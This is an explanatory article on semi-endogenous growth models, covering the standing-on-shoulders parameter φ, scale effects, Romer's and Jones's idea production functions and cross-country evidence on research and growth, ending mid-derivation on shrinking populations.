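# Scale effects in semi-endogenous growth models and the standing-on-shoulders parameter

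## What does a model of growth through ideas look like?

Growth theory is the study of why average incomes rise over decades and centuries. In the United States, income per person has grown by around 2 per cent a year for 150 years, according to Charles Jones's *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022). Robert Solow's 1956 model, long the standard one, attributes lasting growth to better technology but takes the rate of improvement as given. Idea-based models, which Paul Romer gave their modern form in 1990, are meant to explain that rate. In these models, people search for new ideas, and the ideas they find make everyone more productive.

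A model of growth through ideas has to specify how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Past discoveries may help, because researchers build on them, but they may also hinder, because the easiest ideas have already been found. Economists summarise the net effect in a single exponent, φ, the standing-on-shoulders parameter. If φ equals one, a larger economy has a permanently higher growth rate, which economists call a strong scale effect. If φ is below one, a larger economy ends up with higher income per person but no faster growth in the long run, which is a weak scale effect. Models with φ below one are called "semi-endogenous" because research produces the growth, but the long-run rate depends on how fast research input grows, and ultimately on population growth.

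### Ideas and objects

In these models, an idea is a set of instructions for using things, such as a chemical formula or the code of a spreadsheet program. Economists call a tractor a rival good because only one farmer can use it at a time. The tractor's design is nonrival, which means any number of factories can follow it at once without leaving less of it for the others.

Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, retells one of Romer's favourite examples, oral rehydration therapy. Water with a little sugar and some cheap salts, in the right proportions, saves children who would otherwise die of dehydration from diarrhoea. Each child needs their own water, sugar and salts, but the recipe had to be discovered only once and works for all of them.

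Nonrivalry has a consequence for the arithmetic of production. Suppose a firm wants to double its output of antibiotics. It can build a second laboratory identical to the first, with identical equipment and equally skilled chemists, and the two together will make twice as many doses. The firm has doubled every rival input, but it has not had to invent the antibiotic again. In symbols, if output is Y = F(A, X), where A is the stock of ideas and X stands for all the rival inputs, then

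F(A, 2X) = 2·F(A, X).

Production has constant returns to scale in people and machines, so doubling these inputs, X, doubles output F(A, X) when the stock of ideas, A, is fixed. If the stock of ideas doubles too, F(2A, 2X) is greater than 2·F(A, X) as long as more knowledge is of any use. Production therefore has increasing returns to ideas, people and machines together.

Jones (1998), in *Growth*, introduces the same point through costs. Suppose a novel takes 1,000 hours to write and each copy takes one hour to print (the figures are only for illustration). A publisher with 2,000 hours of labour gets 1,000 copies, and one with 4,000 hours gets 3,000. Doubling the labour triples the output because the novel has to be written only once.

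Nonrivalry also explains why income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, whereas for most other inputs only the amount per person matters. One more computer makes one worker more productive, but the first spreadsheet program made any number of workers more productive. Nonrivalry means only that sharing an idea this way is technically feasible. A patent can still keep a firm from using a design, and people can lose an idea altogether, as happened with Roman concrete. Ideas also cross borders, and a small country such as Luxembourg relies on many discovered elsewhere, so "the economy" in these models is best read as the whole group of countries that share discoveries.

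### The simplest economy

Let L be the population. A fixed share s of it does research, so research input is S = s·L, and the rest, L_Y = (1 − s)·L, make goods. Output is

Y = A·L_Y.

Dividing by population gives income per person, y = A·(1 − s). With 1,000 people, 5 per cent of them in research and A at 100, output is 95,000 and income per person is 95. If the population doubles and the ideas stay the same, output doubles but income per person does not change. If A also doubles, output quadruples and income per person doubles.

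This model is drastically simplified. It has no capital, and a rule of thumb sets the research share, whereas markets or a planner would choose it in a fuller model. Jones also gives A an exponent in the output equation to measure how strongly ideas raise production. Setting that exponent to one means choosing units for A in which 1 per cent more A gives 1 per cent more output, which does not affect the argument.

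The model still needs a source for A. The idea production function supplies one:

dA/dt = δ·S^λ·A^φ.

The left side is the amount of new knowledge per unit of time. On the right, δ is a constant that sets the scale, S is research input and A is existing knowledge. Because this is a power function, each exponent is an elasticity, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. The equation assumes that the exponents stay constant as A grows, mostly to keep the algebra short. Cunningham and colleagues do not make this assumption.

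### What existing knowledge does to research

Start with A at 100 and a research force that adds 2 units of knowledge a year, which is growth of 2 per cent. Now move to a later date at which A has reached 200, with the same number of researchers. Doubling A multiplies the output of research by 2^φ, with these results:

| φ | β = 1 − φ | New knowledge per year at A = 200 | Growth rate of A | Research input needed to restore 2% growth (λ = 1) |
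|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 units | 2% | the same |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.83 units | 1.41% | 1.41 times as much |
| 0 | 1 | 2 units | 1% | twice as much |
| −2 | 3 | 0.5 units | 0.25% | 8 times as much |

The third column shows the absolute flow of knowledge and the fourth shows its proportional growth. Much of the confusion in this subject comes from mixing them up. In the row for φ = 0.5, past ideas help researchers. When the stock of knowledge doubles from 100 to 200, the same researchers find 2.83 units a year instead of 2. But growth slows from 2% to about 1.4%, because the flow rises by less than the stock. For any φ between zero and one, a larger stock of knowledge makes researchers more productive but also makes steady percentage growth harder to sustain.

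The claim that "ideas are getting harder to find" can mean that φ is negative, so that the absolute flow of ideas from a given research effort shrinks ("fishing out"), or only that φ is below one. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) intend the weaker claim in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They count ideas in proportional units, so that each new idea raises productivity by a constant percentage, and they concede that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Their title therefore does not imply that science is discovering less each year in absolute terms.

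φ is also a net figure. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, describe two forces inside it. Researchers stand on the shoulders of their predecessors, which pushes φ up. Technological opportunities may run down, which pushes it below zero if the depletion outweighs the help. An estimate of φ = 0 would therefore be compatible with large benefits from past research and equally large depletion. It would not show that either was absent.

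The exponent β = 1 − φ carries the same information from the side of proportional growth. Dividing the idea production function by A gives

(dA/dt)/A = δ·S^λ·A^(−β),

so a 1 per cent rise in A lowers the proportional growth that a given research effort yields by about β per cent. Jones admits to going back and forth between the two forms. β has the convenience of being a positive number in semi-endogenous models, while the sign of φ shows at once whether past discoveries help or hinder. The borderline is φ = 1, Romer's assumption, at which β is zero and a constant research force keeps A growing at a constant rate. Above that line growth would speed up with no extra researchers at all.

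### Duplicated effort

The exponent λ measures how research output responds to the number of people doing research at the same time. Two laboratories may independently find the same improvement to inkjet printing, or several firms may knowingly race for a patent that only one can win. Jones and Williams call this stepping on toes. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles research output. If λ is 0.75, doubling them multiplies output by 2^0.75, or about 1.68, and if λ is 0.5, by about 1.41.

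Low λ and high β can look alike in the data, since both reduce output per researcher as research effort grows. Halving the number of researchers would reduce the duplication that low λ represents, but it would not reverse the depletion of easy discoveries that high β represents. Economists often track research productivity, the proportional growth of A divided by research input, which mixes the two effects. For example, if λ is 0.75 and research input quadruples overnight, research productivity falls by 29 per cent before A has had time to change.

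Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main calculations, partly because they measure research input as spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers, which already gives less weight to less talented (and so lower-paid) recruits. This accounts for falling talent but not for duplicated research. They add that crowding should matter less when research expands gradually over decades than when it doubles within a year, and that economists have no agreed value for λ. As a check, they repeat the exercise with λ at three quarters, and most of the declines in research productivity are smaller but remain.

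### Growth rates and the balanced growth path

The growth rate of A is g_A = (dA/dt)/A, and the growth rate of research input S is g_S. A quantity that grows at 2 per cent a year doubles in about 35 years. What follows needs only two rules. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, and raising a quantity to a power multiplies its growth rate by that power. For example, if S grows at 4 per cent, S^0.5 grows at 2 per cent.

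A balanced growth path is a path on which every variable grows at a constant rate. To find it, take the equation

g_A = δ·S^λ·A^(−β).

If g_A is constant, the right-hand side must be constant too, so its growth rate must be zero. By the two rules that growth rate is λ·g_S − β·g_A. Setting it to zero gives

g_A = (λ/β)·g_S = r·g_S.

The returns to research, r = λ/β, is the growth in A, in percentage points, for each percentage point of growth in research input S, once both growth rates are constant. If λ = 1 and research input grows by 1 per cent a year, then with φ = 0.5, β is 0.5 and r is 2, so A grows by 2 per cent a year. With φ = 0 it grows by 1 per cent, and with φ = −2 by a third of 1 per cent. If φ = −2 and λ is 0.75 instead of 1, r falls to 0.25. In the simple economy the research share is fixed, so S grows as fast as population, and income per person grows at r times the rate of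 population growth.

The formula gives the long-run growth rate, which the economy can take a long time to reach. Away from the balanced path, g_A changes at the proportional rate λ·g_S − β·g_A. Suppose λ = 1, β = 0.5 and research input grows at 1 per cent, so that the long-run rate is 2 per cent, but A is currently growing at 3 per cent. Then g_A falls by only 0.5 per cent of its value in the first year, from 3 per cent to about 2.985 per cent. An economist who observed a decade of this could easily mistake it for a steady state. If β = 0, the term that slows growth disappears, and g_A keeps rising for as long as research input does.

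It is easier to infer r from long-run growth rates than to infer λ and β separately. For example, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how AI could speed up technological progress, cites an estimate of β = 3.1 that assumes λ = 1, but works with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 instead. The implied r is 0.32 for the first pair and 0.31 for the second. The two pairs therefore imply nearly the same long-run growth, even though they imply quite different amounts of duplication.

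Estimating the model requires a measure of A, but nobody observes A directly. The usual proxy for the whole economy is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured labour and capital do not account for. Because TFP is a remainder, it depends on what statisticians subtract. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes how this can go wrong. For instance, if researchers attribute part of past growth to workers moving into jobs that suit them better, they attribute less to ideas, and their estimate of r for the same research spending is lower.

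### Two notations

Papers in this field use different letters for the same quantity, and sometimes the same letter for different quantities. In Jones's 1998 paper, β describes how the variety of products grows with population and is unrelated to 1 − φ. σ is the exponent on A in the output equation in that paper and in the 2022 review, but in most of economics it is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. The table compares the φ form of the 1998 paper with the β form of Bloom and colleagues. Both take λ as 1. With duplication, research input is raised to the power λ and the long-run growth rate is λ times as large.

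| | Jones (φ form) | Bloom and colleagues (β form) |
|---|---|---|
| Idea production function | dA/dt = δ·L_A·A^φ | (dA/dt)/A = α·A^(−β)·S |
| Research input | L_A | S |
| Scale constant | δ | α |
| Role of existing knowledge | φ = 1 − β | β = 1 − φ |
| Past ideas neither help nor hinder | φ = 0 | β = 1 |
| Constant research gives constant growth | φ = 1 | β = 0 |
| Long-run growth of A | g_S/(1 − φ) | g_S/β |

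## Why do the first models make growth rise with the size of the economy?

Three models from the early 1990s treat deliberate research as the source of growth. Romer published the first in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), followed by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman in 1991 and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt in 1992. The models define ideas differently, but in all three the idea production function reduces to dA/dt = δ·S·A, where the exponents on S and A both equal one. The prediction that larger economies grow faster follows directly from those exponents.

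### Three models, one equation

In Romer's model, A is the number of designs, each for a new type of machine that firms use alongside the old ones. The inventor of a machine holds a permanent patent and charges more than the machine costs to make, and the profit pays for the research. The patent covers only production, so anyone may learn from it and every researcher can use the whole stock of designs. Romer makes the strong assumption that a researcher's output rises in proportion to this stock. If A grows at 2 per cent a year, it rises about sevenfold in a century, so an engineer today would produce seven times as many new designs a year as an equally educated engineer a hundred years ago.

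Grossman and Helpman also have a version in which the number of goods is fixed and research improves their quality. In Aghion and Howitt's model, innovations arrive at random, and each makes the previous one obsolete. Suppose that 1,000 researchers make one innovation every five years on average, and that each innovation raises productivity by 10 per cent. Growth is then about 2 per cent a year, and with 2,000 researchers it is about 4 per cent. The fixed 10 per cent amounts to φ = 1, because each innovation adds an amount proportional to the existing stock of knowledge and so has to add more in absolute terms than the last.

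Dividing dA/dt = δ·S·A by A and putting in S = s·L gives the growth rate of A, and so of income per person when s is constant:

g = δ·s·L.

In an economy of 1,000 people with 5 per cent in research, growth of 2 per cent requires δ = 0.0004, so each of the 50 researchers adds 0.04 percentage points to growth every year, however much people already know.

### Why the exponent is one

All three models hold the labour force constant. If an economy starts at 2 per cent growth and never adds a researcher, a φ of 0.5 means that growth falls to 1 per cent after a century and keeps falling towards zero. If φ is 1.5, growth accelerates and A becomes infinite after a century. Growth stays at 2 per cent only if φ = 1, so economists who wanted steady growth from a fixed number of researchers had to assume that value.

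Romer acknowledged that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". The paper justifies the assumption on the grounds that there was no recent evidence of diminishing research opportunities, that a linear equation made the algebra easier, and that the equation's behaviour at values of A far above today's seemed to matter little for the paper's question, which was how other variables affect the growth of A. Romer also noted that if research productivity failed to keep pace with A, skilled people would move from research into manufacturing and growth would slow, and that theory alone could not settle whether this happens.

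The last of Romer's reasons looks weak in hindsight. Whether a subsidy or a larger workforce raises growth permanently or only temporarily depends on φ, so even the paper's answer to its own question depends heavily on the assumption.

### What the equation predicts

If the population doubles and the share of people in research stays the same, the growth rate doubles. In the example above, an economy of 2,000 people with 5 per cent of them in research would grow by 4 per cent a year for ever.

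In Romer's full model people choose how much research to do, and size matters even more. The measure of size there is H, the economy's total stock of education and training, because research uses skill most intensively. A populous country with little schooling therefore counts as small. The growth rate is

g = (δ·H − Λ·ρ) / (1 + θ·Λ),

where ρ measures consumers' impatience, θ their dislike of uneven consumption over time, and Λ is a constant from the production side. For illustration, set δ·H to 0.06, ρ to 0.02, and θ and Λ to one. Growth is 2 per cent, and a third of the human capital works in research. Doubling H raises growth to 5 per cent, because the share in research also rises, to about 42 per cent. At the other extreme, an economy in which δ·H is below Λ·ρ does no research and does not grow at all. Romer offered this as a partial explanation of stagnation in closed economies with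 little human capital.

Merging two identical economies has the same effect as doubling one, provided their researchers do not duplicate each other's work, so opening to trade can raise growth permanently. Romer cited some support from Kenneth Sokoloff's study of patents in early nineteenth-century American counties. Patenting rose sharply in counties that gained water transport through a new canal or a dredged river. This is decent evidence that a larger market draws more people into invention, but it does not show that growth stays higher permanently.

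A research subsidy also raises growth permanently, because it raises s. If a government lifts the research share from 5 to 5.5 per cent of the population, growth rises from 2 to 2.2 per cent, while the number of people making goods falls by about 0.5 per cent. Income per person is lower at first, but it is roughly a fifth higher after a century than it would be without the subsidy, and nearly 50 per cent higher after two centuries, and the gap keeps widening. In Romer's model, a subsidy to machinery does not raise long-run growth, because it increases the value of skilled people equally in manufacturing and research.

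The most awkward prediction is that growth accelerates when the population grows. If L grows at a constant rate n, then g = δ·s·L also grows at rate n, so the growth rate rises exponentially, as Jones points out in the 1998 paper. With population growth of 1 per cent a year, an economy that starts at 2 per cent growth reaches 4 per cent after 70 years and 8 per cent after 140. Income per person is then about 450 times its starting level, compared with about 16 times at a steady 2 per cent. This problem does not arise within any of the three models, because each assumes a constant labour force.

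An increase in research effort has the same effect on growth whatever its source. Suppose growth is 2 per cent and the number of researchers rises fivefold over 37 years at a constant rate. Growth should reach 10 per cent by the end, and income per person should be more than six times as high as at the start. Duplicated effort makes the rise in growth smaller, but with φ = 1 and λ lowered to 0.5, growth still goes from 2 to about 4.5 per cent.

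### Growth rates and research effort in the twentieth century

A fivefold increase over 37 years is close to what happened in the United States. *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones 1995) compares the number of scientists and engineers in research with TFP growth in four countries.

| Country | Period for researchers | Scientists and engineers in research | Trend in TFP growth |
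|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1950 to late 1980s | from under 200,000 to almost 1 million | no distinct trend |
| Japan | 1965 to 1987 | from about 120,000 to over 400,000 | downward |
| France | 1965 to late 1980s | strong upward trend | downward |
| Germany | 1965 to late 1980s | strong upward trend | no distinct trend |

With φ = 1 and λ = 1, TFP growth should have risen about fivefold in the United States and more than threefold in Japan, but it rose in neither country. Measuring research by real spending instead of headcount gives much the same result. Jones called the prediction "wildly at odds with empirical evidence". A second paper from the same year, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, rejects it on the same kind of evidence and then proposes a modified version of Romer's model.

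Over the longer period from 1880 to 1987, American income per person grew at a nearly constant rate. Jones fitted a straight line to the logarithm of income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987. The line overestimated income in 1987 by only about 5 per cent. Average growth was 1.81 per cent a year before 1929 and 1.75 per cent afterwards. From 1950 to 1987 it was 1.91 per cent, enough to double income per person, whereas the calculation above implies a more than sixfold rise.

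Annual growth rates are noisy, so these averages are less precise than they look. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88. The data are therefore consistent with a moderate acceleration but not with a rise from 2 to 10 per cent, so the test counts against these models, though it would be a poor test of a theory that predicted a smaller rise.

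The evidence from other rich countries is less clear. Among fourteen other economies in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Jones found significantly faster growth after the Second World War than before 1929 in Australia, Austria, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. This is consistent with a scale effect, but also with rebuilding, since the war had badly damaged all of these countries except Australia. Growth in Austria, Germany, Italy and Japan then declined significantly after 1950, which fits rebuilding better, because a scale effect should have raised it.

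The American figures also bear on the claim about subsidies, because the research share, s, rose along with the population. According to Jones (2002), the share of American workers doing research tripled between 1950 and 1993, to more than three quarters of 1 per cent. It hardly matters for the test whether policy or the market caused this, because a lasting rise in s should have raised growth permanently in either case, and it did not.

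The prediction may still hold in some eras. Michael Kremer found that faster growth with larger populations fits the record before the twentieth century, though a model with φ below one also fits that record.

### Ideas from abroad, long delays and offsetting forces

A defender of φ = 1 might object that a country is the wrong unit, since ideas cross borders. This explains why small countries do not grow more slowly than large ones, but it is much less helpful in explaining the trend over time. Jones pooled the four countries and pointed out that a sum of rising series also rises. The prediction could hold only if the rest of the world had cut its research by enough to offset the American, Japanese, French and German increases, and nobody suggests that it did.

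Research may also take decades to raise productivity. Jones addresses this only in a footnote, which reports that regressions of TFP growth on research effort show a zero or negative long-run response with or without lags. A stronger reply is that if research effort grows steadily, a delay postpones the rise in growth but doesn't reduce it. With a delay of 20 years, American growth in 1970 would reflect the number of researchers in 1950, and growth in 1987 would reflect the number in 1967. At the average pace of the period, that number about doubled between 1950 and 1967, so growth should have doubled between 1970 and 1987. With a delay of 30 years, the whole fivefold increase in researchers should have shown up in growth by the late 2010s. Yet Jones's 2022 review still describes American growth as around 2 per cent a year over 150 years. Only an even longer delay could reconcile the prediction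 with the data, and it is hard to see how anyone could then test the models.

The remaining possibility is that something else has held growth down. Jones allows for this in principle, but its effect would have to grow exponentially, at nearly the same rate as research effort, for decades and in several countries at once. Bad policy and bad luck do not behave like that. A more natural candidate is a steady fall in δ, the productivity of research, as knowledge accumulates. But if δ falls by β per cent whenever A rises by 1 per cent, the equation becomes the idea production function with φ = 1 − β, which contradicts the assumption that φ equals one.

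### Scale effects in emerging economies

Most of this evidence comes from rich countries. Luintel and Pourpourides (2022), in *New Results and a Model of Scale Effects on Growth*, ran the same test separately on 19 OECD countries from 1965 to 2016 and on 26 emerging economies from 1988 to 2016. They related each country's annual growth rate to the logarithms of its number of researchers and its real capital spending on research.

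Luintel and Pourpourides used two measures partly for a statistical reason. Growth rates fluctuate around a stable average, while research effort trends upwards, and regressing a stable series on a single trending one can give spurious results. But if two trending series move together over the long run, some combination of them is stable, and a regression on both is valid. Luintel and Pourpourides tested for this in both groups and found that researchers and capital spending do move together. Their estimates, with standard errors in brackets, are as follows.

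| | Emerging: growth of income per person | Emerging: TFP growth | OECD: growth of income per person | OECD: TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers (log) | 0.045 (0.018) | 0.024 (0.014) | 0.013 (0.009) | −0.002 (0.007) |
| Research capital spending (log) | 0.016 (0.009) | 0.027 (0.011) | −0.0004 (0.005) | −0.004 (0.003) |

A coefficient of 0.045 means that 1 per cent more researchers raises annual growth by 0.045 percentage points. For China, which grew by an average of 8.19 per cent a year, that would raise growth to about 8.24 per cent. All four estimates for emerging economies are positive, but two are significant only at the 10 per cent level. Without China, the effect of researchers is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, while the effect of capital spending remains distinguishable from zero. None of the OECD estimates is significant, even when the sample is restricted to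 the years after 1988.

In Romer's equation, g = δ·S, 1 per cent more research raises the growth rate by 1 per cent of its value, so the coefficient should equal the growth rate. That is about 0.027 for the average emerging economy in the sample and 0.02 for the average OECD country. The OECD estimate for researchers is 0.013 with a standard error of 0.009, which is compatible with both zero and 0.02. The regression is therefore weak evidence against a strong scale effect in rich countries. Jones's comparison of trends is much stronger evidence. The regression largely excludes those trends, because it gives each country its own trend and removes whatever is common to all countries in a given year.

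The positive estimates for emerging economies don't support φ = 1 either. In the equation g_A = δ·S^λ·A^(−β), a jump in research input raises growth immediately for any value of φ, as long as λ is above zero. The value of φ determines whether the extra growth lasts. Luintel and Pourpourides interpret their results this way. They build a model in which the exponents on existing knowledge lie between zero and one, and the effect of research on growth is large during a country's transition and fades as it approaches its balanced growth path. They assume that rich countries are near that path and emerging economies are far from it.

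This is plausible, but the argument is partly circular, since they treat the missing scale effects as a sign that rich countries are close to the balanced path. Research in an emerging economy may also raise growth by helping firms adopt technology from abroad, and that effect would end once the country caught up. The emerging-economy data cover at most 29 years, which is too short to distinguish a permanent rise in growth from one that fades slowly.

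## How does a smaller exponent on existing knowledge solve the problem?

If the number of researchers rises fivefold and growth stays the same, something must be offsetting the extra research. Jones proposed in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that the accumulation of knowledge is what offsets it. The paper keeps most of Romer's model but lets φ take values below one.

### The long-run growth rate

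With a constant share s of people in research, research input S = s·L grows at the same rate n as the population. The growing research force then raises the growth rate g while the growing stock of knowledge lowers it, so that

dg/dt = g·(λ·n − β·g).

Setting the bracket to zero gives Jones's result:

g* = λ·n/β = λ·n/(1 − φ).

Growth speeds up when it is below g* and slows when it is above, so the economy approaches g* from any starting point.

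Neither L nor s appears in g*, so an economy of 2,000 people grows no faster in the long run than one of 1,000 if their populations grow at the same rate. The examples below mostly use λ = 1 and β = 3.1, an estimate for the American economy, so φ is −2.1 and r is 0.32. With these values, if the population grows by 1 per cent a year, A grows by 0.32 per cent a year in the long run.

### From the growth rate to the level of income

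Solving g = δ·S^λ·A^(−β) for A on the balanced growth path gives

A = (δ/g*)^(1/β)·(s·L)^r,

and income per person is y = (1 − s)·A. Doubling the population now multiplies income per person by 2^r. With r = 0.32 the larger economy is 25 per cent richer at every date, and with φ = 0.5, which makes r equal to 2, it is four times as rich. As φ approaches one, r rises without limit, and the effect on the level of income turns into an effect on its growth rate, as Groth (2016) explains in *Robustness issues and scale effects*.

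Some effect of size has to remain, because a larger population can spread the cost of each discovery more widely. Jones argues in *Growth and Ideas* (2004) that this weak scale effect is so closely tied to nonrivalry that rejecting it largely means rejecting idea-based growth theory.

The research share also affects only the level. In the earlier example with φ = 1, a subsidy raised the share from 5 to 5.5 per cent and the gain in income kept widening. With β = 3.1, the same increase eventually leaves A 3.1 per cent higher than it would have been. Income rises by less, about 2.6 per cent, because fewer people make goods.

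### How long "temporary" lasts

Suppose the research share doubles overnight. With λ = 1, the growth rate doubles at once, since research input has doubled and A has not yet changed. A then rises faster than before, which gradually brings growth back down.

To follow the path exactly, consider A^β instead of A. By the chain rule its rate of change is β·A^(β−1)·dA/dt. Substituting dA/dt = δ·S^λ·A^(1−β) makes the powers of A cancel, which leaves β·δ·S^λ. Adding this up over time gives

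A^β = A_0^β + β·δ·∫S^λ dt,

where A_0 is the stock of knowledge at the start. With λ = 1 the integral is simply the total amount of research done since then.

On the old balanced path, A^β grows at the rate λ·n. Doubling S doubles everything that research adds to A^β, so after t years A is (2 − e^(−λnt))^(1/β) times what it would have been. With population growth of 1 per cent, the results are:

| Years after the research share doubles | Growth rate of A | A compared with no change in the share |
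|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65% | the same |
| 10 | 0.59% | 3% higher |
| 40 | 0.49% | 10% higher |
| 100 | 0.40% | 17% higher |
| 200 | 0.35% | 22% higher |
| Long run | 0.32% | 25% higher |

Growth takes about 40 years to return halfway to its old rate, and the last part of the adjustment is slower still. If g differs from g* by a small amount ε, dg/dt is approximately −λ·n·ε, so the gap closes at the rate λ·n. At 1 per cent a year, a small gap takes 69 years to halve. If research input grew at 3 per cent instead, it would take 23 years.

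β does not appear in that speed, although Jones's 2022 review concludes that half-lives are very sensitive to it. For an economy that starts at 2 per cent growth and is heading for 1 per cent, the review gives a half-life of 203 years with β = 0.2, 41 years with β = 1 and 14 years with β = 3. The difference arises because Jones holds long-run growth at 1 per cent. Since β·g* = λ·n, a higher β then requires research input to grow faster, and the faster growth of research shortens the transition.

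Such transitions may account for most of modern growth. Jones divides the roughly 2 per cent annual growth of American income per person since 1950 as follows:

| Source | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Rising research share | 0.7 |
| More education | 0.5 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| Better allocation of workers and other inputs | 0.3 |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 |

Only population growth can continue indefinitely, because the research share cannot exceed one and years of schooling cannot rise forever if lives are finite. By these figures, more than 80 per cent of the growth came from level effects, and growth could eventually fall to about 0.3 per cent.

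Jones sets r at one third, takes labour-force growth to be 1 per cent and attributes the rest of the growth from ideas to a rising research share. Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the figure for the research share is especially uncertain. If r were one, population growth would account for the full percentage point of growth that Jones attributes to ideas.

### Why research might become harder

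A β of 3.1 measures how quickly research becomes harder but doesn't explain why. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, derives the increasing difficulty from a search model in which researchers draw possible production techniques at random and patent one only if it beats the best technique in use.

Breakthroughs in such a search become rarer even if researchers are as able as ever. The tenth draw from a fixed distribution has a one in ten chance of being the best so far, and the thousandth has a one in a thousand chance. A steady flow of breakthroughs therefore requires the total number of draws, and so the number of researchers, to grow exponentially. Kortum wanted to explain this pattern because patenting had stayed roughly constant for forty years while research employment had risen sharply.

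Productivity grows at a constant rate only if the breakthroughs also stay the same size in percentage terms. They do if the draws follow a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of rare, very good techniques. *Innovation as a search process*, a lecture note on Kortum's model, gives a simplified version in which the chance that a draw beats current productivity A is (X/A)^θ. X is the lowest productivity a draw can have, and θ, which is above one, determines how rare the best techniques are.

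If θ is 3, an average breakthrough raises productivity by 50 per cent, however advanced the economy is, but each doubling of A cuts the chance of a breakthrough to an eighth of its previous level. Growth is proportional to S·A^(−θ), so β equals θ. With a thinner tail, breakthroughs would become smaller in percentage terms as well as rarer as A rose, and even an exponentially growing research force could not keep growth constant.

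The lecture note points out that researchers in this version learn nothing about where to look, so they keep drawing from the same range of techniques as the state of the art advances. If X rises in proportion to A, the chance of a breakthrough stops falling, and a fixed number of researchers can sustain constant growth, as when φ = 1. In an intermediate case, X might rise as A^κ, with κ between zero and one, and β would then be θ·(1 − κ). For example, with θ = 3 and κ = 0.5, β is 1.5. The search model therefore explains how φ could be below one, but the value of φ still depends on how much past discoveries improve the range of techniques from which researchers draw.

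Segerstrom (1998), in *Endogenous Growth without Scale Effects*, starts instead from Grossman and Helpman's model, in which each innovation moves a product one rung up a quality ladder. According to Li (1998), in a comment of the same title, the main change is that research becomes progressively more difficult. If each rung raises productivity by 10 per cent and β is 3.1, each rung takes 34 per cent more research than the one before. After ten rungs, productivity is 2.6 times as high and the next rung takes 19 times as much research as the first.

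Segerstrom's model also explains why patent counts stayed flat while research employment rose, because the economy makes a constant number of quality improvements a year. Patent counts support either model only if the average patent represents the same percentage improvement over time. If patents became more valuable, a flat count would be compatible with a smaller β.

### Just below and just above one

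With a constant number of researchers, the formula for A^β gives a growth rate after t years of g_0/(1 + β·g_0·t), where g_0 is the initial rate. Starting from 2 per cent, a small change in φ eventually makes an enormous difference:

| φ | Growth after 100 years | Later |
|---|---|---|
| −2.1 | 0.28% | fades towards zero |
| 0.95 | 1.82% | 1% after 1,000 years, then fades towards zero |
| 1 | 2% | 2% for ever |
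| 1.05 | 2.22% | A becomes infinite after 1,000 years |

Economists call φ = 1 a knife-edge for this reason. Groth cites Robert Solow, who described such an assumption as an "extreme case, not something intermediate". Constant returns to machines and workers are justified because a factory can be copied, but Groth points out that no similar argument requires research output to double when knowledge doubles.

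Over a century with a constant number of researchers, though, φ = 0.95 and φ = 1 are hard to tell apart in practice. *Growth and Ideas* makes the related point that the evidence does not necessarily rule out φ = 0.95. This seems too generous if λ = 1. A fivefold rise in researchers over 37 years would then raise growth from 2 to 10 per cent if φ were 1, and to 9.2 per cent if φ were 0.95. The American record therefore counts against values just below 1 almost as strongly as against 1 itself, unless duplicated effort makes λ much smaller. Groth likewise suspects that the simpler model is a good approximation only if φ is closer to 1 than the evidence warrants.

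### Policy and the need for more people

Governments can permanently raise growth in Romer's model, but in Jones's model a research subsidy or a lower tax on capital changes the level of income without changing the long-run growth rate, λ·n/(1 − φ). Economists who disliked this result developed second-generation models, in which the number of products grows with the population, partly so that policy could again affect long-run growth.

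A level effect can still be very valuable, since a 25 per cent gain in productivity lasts indefinitely, even after growth returns to normal. The result has exceptions. *Growth and Ideas* cites a model by Guido Cozzi in which policy can raise long-run growth by steering research towards fields with larger knowledge spillovers. Policy can also affect long-run growth by changing population growth. A research subsidy that leads people to spend more time on research and have fewer children can reduce long-run growth while still making people better off.

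Lasting growth at a constant percentage rate requires an ever larger population, a condition many economists also find hard to accept. If population is constant, A still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With β = 3.1 and initial growth of 1 per cent a year, A is 58 per cent higher after a century and about three times as high after a thousand years.

Growth might come from better researchers instead of more researchers, but Jones thinks this is unlikely to continue permanently. If each year of education raises a researcher's productivity by 5 per cent, 20 years of education make every generation more productive than unskilled workers by the same factor. Robert Lucas avoids this limit in his 1988 model by assuming that people with twice as much human capital accumulate it twice as fast. Across generations, this would mean that a child whose parents have twice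 the human capital of another child's parents learns twice as much per hour. Jones sees essentially no evidence for this, and it would amount to another exponent of exactly one. Groth suggests that cities and digital technology may compensate for slower population growth for a long time.

Critics have also applied the knife-edge argument to Jones's own model, because steady population growth requires the exponent on L in dL/dt = n·L to be exactly one. Jones replies that population growth is a historical fact and that living things, such as dividing cells, reproduce in proportion to their number. This reply defends the form of the equation well, but it does not show that n will stay positive.

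Even if growth depends on population, no single country needs to raise its birth rate to keep its income rising. Ideas cross borders, so n is the population growth rate of all knowledge-producing countries combined. Groth adds that congestion and global warming are reasons not to promote population growth worldwide.

### What a shrinking population does

In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) asks what happens if the population growth rate, n, is negative. He cites United Nations figures from 2019 showing that women in high-income countries were having 1.7 children on average, while a stable population needs slightly more than two.

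Let research input fall at a rate η, so that S = S_0·e^(−ηt). The integral of S^λ over t years is S_0^λ·(1 − e^(−ληt))/(λη). Putting this into the formula for A^β and dividing by A_0^β gives

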